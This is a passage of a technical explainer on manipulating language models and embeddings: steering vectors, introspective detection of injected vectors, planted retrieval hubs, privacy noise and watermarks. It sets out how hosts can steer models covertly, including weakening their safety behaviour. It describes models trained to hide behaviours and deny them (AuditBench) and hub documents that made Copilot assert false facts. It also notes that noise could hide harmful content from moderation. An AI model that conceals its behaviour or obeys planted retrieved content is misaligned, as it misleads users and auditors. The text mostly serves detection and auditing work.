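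They also computed their difference of means in a non-standard way, averaging positive and negative sentences together and subtracting the average of random sentences. The vector therefore points towards emotional text in general, not from negative to positive. They did this to make the comparison fair, because their conceptors also learn from both ends of a concept. On 500 new prompts, the sentiment conceptor moved the larger Gemma model's answers in the desired direction 72% of the time, against 61% for the better of the two vector methods. For depression, the figures were 57% and 55%. These results leave open how conceptors would compare with an ordinary vector from negative to positive.

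A conceptor trained on both ends has no fixed direction and multiplies what is already in the hidden state, so it can strengthen a model's existing lean. On political questions, it raised Gemma-2-2B's probability for the left-leaning answer from 0.64 to 0.80. Steering toward the opposite lean requires a vector, or a conceptor trained on one side only.

The regions may also capture more than the concepts they are named after. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 200 sentences per concept, which can span at most 200 directions. With an aperture of 10, the sentiment conceptors for Gemma-2-2B kept the equivalent of 196.4 of those directions on average, so they kept nearly everything the sentences contained, including what had nothing to do with sentiment.

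### Why some behaviours steer unreliably

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) recounts earlier findings that steering has close to no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and that some behaviours hardly respond at all. Braun looked for the cause in the data used to train the vectors, which he computed as differences of means for 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Two measurements predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably.

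The first is how well the differences within the pairs agree. In the example with coffee and exercise, the differences were (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with their average, (0, 2). If they had been (3, 2) and (−3, 2), the cosines would fall to 0.55 but the average would be the same, so the steering vector alone doesn't show how well the differences agree. In the second case, adding the trait to a text about coffee takes a rather different step from adding it to one about exercise, and (0, 2) approximates both poorly.

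The second measurement is how well the vector separates the two groups of hidden states. We project all of them onto the steering vector and divide the distance between the group averages by the standard deviation within the groups. If the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, the result is 4, and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, the result is 1, and many texts without the trait lie further along the vector than some texts with it. Adding the same vector to every text will then shift some too much and others too little.

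Braun explains both by proposing that one direction doesn't describe the behaviour well because the model represents it non-linearly, as some models do with the days of the week. Mixed training data could produce the same measurements. If a set of "sycophantic" prompts contains both flattery and giving in to wrong claims, each may have a good direction of its own, and the average would mix the two.

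He also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to help with a behaviour that is hard to steer, and two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have similar effects.

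Both measurements need only the hidden states used to make the vector, so they take very little computation compared with generating and judging hundreds of answers. The thresholds come from one model released in 2023 and questions with two possible answers, so they may not apply to long texts or larger models. The measurements are most useful for ruling out behaviours that a vector is unlikely to steer well. If the differences point in different directions or the groups overlap heavily, a written instruction or a trained token is probably a better choice than adding a larger multiple of the same vector.

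## Manipulating answers and hiding content with the same operations

Often one person adds a steering vector and another reads the answer, and the reader may not know about the vector. Similar arithmetic can push a planted document to the top of search results or hide what a text is about. What someone can do depends on whether they control the model's hidden states, the collection a search system draws on, or the embeddings themselves.

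### Steering that the reader can't see

Only someone running a model can change its hidden states. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this, but its customers can't. With an open-weight model, anyone can, including a website that hosts it for others. Someone who redistributes the model can also build the change into the copy, because a vector that stays the same for every token adds only a few thousand fixed numbers to the model.

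A steering vector leaves no trace in the prompt, and at a moderate strength the answer can read normally. If a host steers a model towards one brand of car, a user who asks which car to buy still gets a fluent, relevant answer. Steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

If the change is in the model's files, anyone with the developer's originals can find it by comparing the two. If the host adds the vector only while the model runs, we have to ask both versions the same questions and compare their answers. If the original recommends the brand in 50% of its answers and the steered version in 60%, we would need about 400 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

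### Asking the model whether it notices

A user could also ask the model whether anything is interfering with it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can answer this. He told them that he might inject a "thought" into their hidden states, then asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. Each thought was a vector, and the one for "dust" was the hidden state for the prompt "Tell me about dust" minus the average hidden state for other words.

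A model steered towards dust will tend to mention dust anyway, so Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injection before naming the right concept. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Injecting the same vectors didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes 42% of the time with the injection and 20% without it, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. So a user who doesn't already suspect steering would learn little by asking.

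Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts, mainly with Gemma3-27B. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model answered that it detected nothing, although its hidden states contained a clear signal that faded in the last layers. It detected far more injections when given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) instead trained seven models to detect injections.

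| Study and model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the right concept | 0 of 100 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B at strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | Not given |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa, Qwen 2.5 32B, untrained | 7.9% | Not given |
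| Fonseca Rivera and Africa, Qwen 2.5 32B, trained | 95.5% | 0% |

Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The models also detect injections better than they identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently apples.

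#### Detection or a tendency to say yes

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for some of these results. Strong injections in early layers made a model more likely to say "yes" in general, and this shift accounted for all of its apparent ability to detect them.

That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma3-27B. If detection were only a push towards "yes" along one direction, then for any two concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A would push in opposite ways, and at most one could trigger a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, and in 23.3% of them both vectors triggered a report. The paper traced detection to features that respond to many different injected directions and switch off other features that, by default, make the model answer "no".

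The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. The version of Gemma3-27B trained only to predict text reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Adding a single trained vector to the finished model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

#### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Detection rates ranged from 43.3% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The trained Gemma 2 9B also recognised vectors made by other methods, but mainly if they pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors. It detected 64 to 96% of vectors whose cosine with the training vectors was 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those with a cosine below 0.3. Two vectors with a low cosine can have similar effects on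 a model's answers, so a vector that the model misses could still be harmful.

The training also made some models less capable. Gemma 2 9B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the learned weight changes to 90% of their original size kept detection at 100% but raised the mathematics score to only 33.2%.

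Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards particular wrong answers, and all five gave those answers more often after being trained to detect steering. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. A host who wants to steer a model covertly can also choose one without this training.

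#### Steering as a tool for auditors

An auditor with full access to a model can use steering to look for a hidden slant. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it when asked. One of its tools produces answers to the same prompt with and without steering. The steering vector is the difference between the model's hidden states for prompts that ask it to be honest and prompts that ask it to be deceptive.

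*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports how often an AI agent found the hidden behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B. The agent succeeded in about 42 to 44% of cases without steering, 35 to 39% with AuditBench's honesty vector, and 83 to 91% with a new honesty vector added in a different way. Auditors therefore can't assume that every honesty vector will help. The hidden behaviours came from training, so the results don't show how well the method would uncover a slant that comes from an added vector.

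### Documents that match every query

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for the documents closest to a question and puts them in the prompt, and the language model bases its answer on them. Someone who can add documents to the collection, for example through a web page or shared folder, may therefore be able to influence the answers without access to the model.

A single document can appear in the results for many unrelated queries. Dot products are linear, so a document's average score over many queries is its dot product with m, the average of the query vectors. Among all vectors of length 1, the one that points in the direction of m has the highest average score. For example, the vector (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the unrelated queries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It ranks first for any of these queries whose best genuine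 document scores below 0.58.

Crowding raises the central vector's score. If many queries have a cosine of c with one another, the central vector has a cosine of about √c with each, which is 0.55 for c = 0.3 and 0.84 for c = 0.7. Honest documents also score higher in a crowded space, so crowding alone doesn't make the central vector outrank them.

A hub is a document that appears in the results for unusually many queries. Some documents become hubs by accident, and others are planted. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment on searching images by caption, in which one planted hub based on 100 captions ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. Correct matches between text and images may be easy to outrank because they often have low scores, as they did in BLIP. The paper also cites a demonstration by the security firm Zenity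 Labs, in which a single document made Microsoft 365 Copilot answer confidently with false facts.

#### Finding the hubs

The user sees only the answer and perhaps a link to its source. The operator of the search system is better placed to notice a hub, because it appears in the results for far too many queries. Habler and colleagues, most of whom work at Cisco, built a scanner that looks for this in four ways:

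- It runs up to 10,000 queries and counts how often each document is among the top 20, giving more weight to higher ranks. It compares these counts with the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort the mean.
- It checks whether the queries that return a document come from many unrelated topics.
- It changes the queries slightly and checks whether the document stays in the results.
- It looks for groups of near-identical documents.

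They planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. The ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. In a collection of 5,005 financial texts, the five planted hubs were the five highest-scoring items. On one image collection, counting appearances alone placed 80% of the hubs among the top ten items. Adding the check for unrelated topics raised this to 100%, slightly better than using all the checks together.

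Hubs that target a single topic are harder to find. When Habler and colleagues planted ten of these alongside 15 harmless hubs that matched queries on all topics, the harmless hubs filled the review list. A second scan using only queries on the targeted topic found all ten, so an operator has to scan each sensitive topic separately.

To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary web passages with no planted hubs. Of these, 99.9% scored below 5.0, while planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. The gap is encouraging, but the scores come from different collections, so a fairer test would plant hubs among the million passages. They also didn't test attackers who know about the scanner and try to avoid it.

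The method depends on hubs being rare. Counting appearances separated hubs from other documents perfectly when hubs made up at most 2% of a collection. At 30%, separation fell to 0.82 on average and to 0.62 for computer code, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A document aimed at a single question would also be hard to find, because an honest answer lies close to that question too. After finding a hub, the operator can delete it or subtract a penalty from its score.

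### Hiding sensitive content in stored embeddings

Inversion can recover much of a short text from its embedding, so people who store embeddings with an outside provider may want to hide what the texts contain. One defence is to add a random vector to each embedding before uploading it. The standard version adds a vector z with probability proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), so a smaller ε means more noise. If the embeddings of two texts are a distance D apart, any noisy vector is at most e^(εD) times as likely to come from one text as from the other. With ε = 10, this factor is 2.7 for D = 0.1 but 148 for D = 0.5, so the guarantee protects small differences between texts much better than large ones.

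This noise is equally strong in all directions, so it damages harmless content as much as sensitive content. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) add more noise to the coordinates that carry a chosen concept, such as names or diseases. They take sentences that contain the sensitive words, make copies without those words, and learn which few coordinates best distinguish the two groups. Each coordinate gets a weight, and its noise is proportional to the square root of that weight. A coordinate with a weight of 1.8 gets three times as much noise as one with a weight of 0.2.

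In the next table, leakage is how often vec2text recovered the sensitive words. Usefulness is the embeddings' score on STS12, a test of how well they capture similarity between sentences.

| ε | Leakage, uniform noise | Leakage, concept-aware | Usefulness, uniform noise | Usefulness, concept-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.1% | 60.1% | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| 40 | 48.5% | 47.5% | 74.0 | 74.2 |
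| 20 | 38.2% | 37.0% | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| 10 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 4.3% | 29.3 | 34.1 |

Moderate noise (ε = 20) reduces leakage by more than a third and usefulness by only one point. Reducing leakage below 5% removes more than half of the usefulness, even with concept-aware noise. The advantage of concept-aware noise is clearest when we compare the two types of noise at the same usefulness. At a usefulness of 65.3, leakage is 19.3% with concept-aware noise and, by rough interpolation, about 28% with uniform noise.

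On hospital notes at ε = 10, concept-aware noise reduced leakage of the patient's sex from 88% to 28%, while uniform noise reduced it to 43%. Leakage of diseases fell from 70% to 18% with concept-aware noise and to 23% with uniform noise.

These figures may understate the risk, because they depend on the attack. At ε = 10 on STS12, a simple classifier that predicts which words a text contains still recovered 29.6% of the sensitive words, more than vec2text did. The formal guarantee is also weak for coordinates with a weight of zero, which get almost no noise. In Tsai and colleagues' formula, a difference in such a coordinate counts 1,000 times as much, which leaves practically no guarantee there, although they call the guarantee comparable to that of uniform noise up to constant factors.

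The noise also hides concepts close to the chosen one. When Tsai and colleagues protected particular weekdays, leakage fell by 76% for those words, by 46% for similar words and by 12% for unrelated ones. The provider receives a vector of the usual length and format, so someone could use the same method to hide harmful content from a moderation system that checks embeddings. Checking the original text would avoid this problem.

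*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces each document's embedding with embeddings of questions the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and the database stores the embeddings of a varied selection of them. A search finds the document if the user's query is close to one of the stored questions. An attacker who inverts a stored vector gets a question about one aspect of the document, not the document itself. The attack recovered 27% of the documents' words on average, or 34% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. The questions can still reveal what a document is about, which may be the sensitive part.

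### Hiding what someone is searching for

Even when stored documents are protected, a search provider sees the query's text or embedding, which can reveal an illness or a business plan.

The oldest remedy is to send decoy queries along with the real one. With nine decoys that look real, an observer has a one in ten chance of picking the right query. The results are as good as before, but the provider has to run ten searches instead of one.

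Realistic decoys are hard to make. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) compared real queries from AOL users with decoys from TrackMeNot, a tool that generates them automatically. Four simple classifiers told them apart with 72 to 84% accuracy. If an observer's classifier is right 80% of the time for both real queries and decoys, then among one real query and nine decoys it marks on average 0.8 real queries and 1.8 decoys as real. A marked query is therefore real about 31% of the time, compared with 10% for a query picked at random. Over many searches, a person's recurring interests would probably reveal even more.

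Another approach sends a single query but adds noise to its embedding. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), the provider uses the noisy vector to find a shortlist of documents, and a slower private computation then picks the best ones. The paper measures how well an observer could infer properties of the query text from the noisy vector. It reports this as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

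| ε, one type of noise | Topic | Sentiment | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Even the strongest noise left much of the topic visible. This is hard to avoid, because the provider can't make a useful shortlist without knowing roughly what the query is about.

Encryption avoids this compromise but is slow. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (Tremblay Thibault, 2026) treats a search as multiplying the table of document vectors by the query vector, which a server can do while the query stays encrypted. Rounding each coordinate to three bits, or eight possible values, makes this practical and largely preserves the quality of the results. A query to a collection the size of a clinical reference work still takes one to three minutes of server time. The method also lets the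 user verify that the server searched the agreed collection correctly, but it can't rule out that someone planted a hub there beforehand.

### Secret marks of ownership

A customer of a company that sells embeddings can collect the embeddings of many texts, train a model to reproduce them, and sell the copy as a rival service. To help prove the copying, the company can mix a secret vector into some of its outputs as a watermark, so that the copy learns to reproduce it too. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) lists five requirements for such a watermark: it should be hard to notice, leave the embeddings useful, survive attempts to remove it, carry over to copies, and not lead to false accusations.

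*Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GeoMark. The company keeps secret the embedding w of an ordinary text and five other embeddings, called anchors, that lie far from w and from one another. If the embedding e of a customer's text is among the 4% closest to any anchor, the company replaces it with e + 0.4w, rescaled to length 1. It leaves all other embeddings unchanged.

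If e is (1, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), the customer receives (0.97, 0.25). This vector has a cosine of 0.97 with e and 0.78 with w, compared with 0.6 between e and w. In tests on four datasets, the average cosine between original and protected embeddings was between 97.5% and 98.2%, and classifiers were about as accurate with the protected embeddings as with the originals.

The mark could still affect vector arithmetic. If a text about cats gets the mark and a text about dogs doesn't, the difference between their embeddings contains part of w, which has nothing to do with either animal. Chen and colleagues tested classification but not such differences.

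To check a suspect model, the company uses it to embed the secret text, texts that would have received the mark, and texts that would not. If the model is a copy, embeddings of the texts that would have been marked should be closer to the secret text's embedding than the others are, and a statistical test shows whether the difference could be due to chance. These requests look ordinary, as *From Essence to Defense* (2025) points out for a similar method, so the suspect model's owner has no obvious reason to treat them differently.

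Chen and colleagues compared GeoMark with three earlier methods, WARDEN, EspeW and WET, after various attempts to remove the mark. "Yes" means the test still identified the copy on all four datasets.

| Method | Texts reworded | Coordinates shifted or dropped | Suspected mark subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | No | Yes | No |
| EspeW | No | Yes | Yes |
| WET | Yes | No | Yes |
| GeoMark | Yes | Yes | Yes |

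WARDEN and EspeW mark texts that contain certain trigger words, and rewording can remove those words. GeoMark relies on where a text's embedding lies, which rewording changes less. GeoMark's developers produced these results using attacks they chose, and an attacker who knows how GeoMark works might do better.

A false accusation of copying could do harm, so a test's results on models that aren't copies matter as much as its results on copies. GeoMark showed no significant difference in models trained on unmarked embeddings. RegionMarker, another method, which Chen and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, wrongly identified such models as copies on three of the four datasets. Even a sound test will wrongly flag about one in 20 such models at the threshold they used, p < 0.05. Every copy in the GeoMark tests had a p-value below 0.002, so a threshold of 0.01 would still have caught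 them all.
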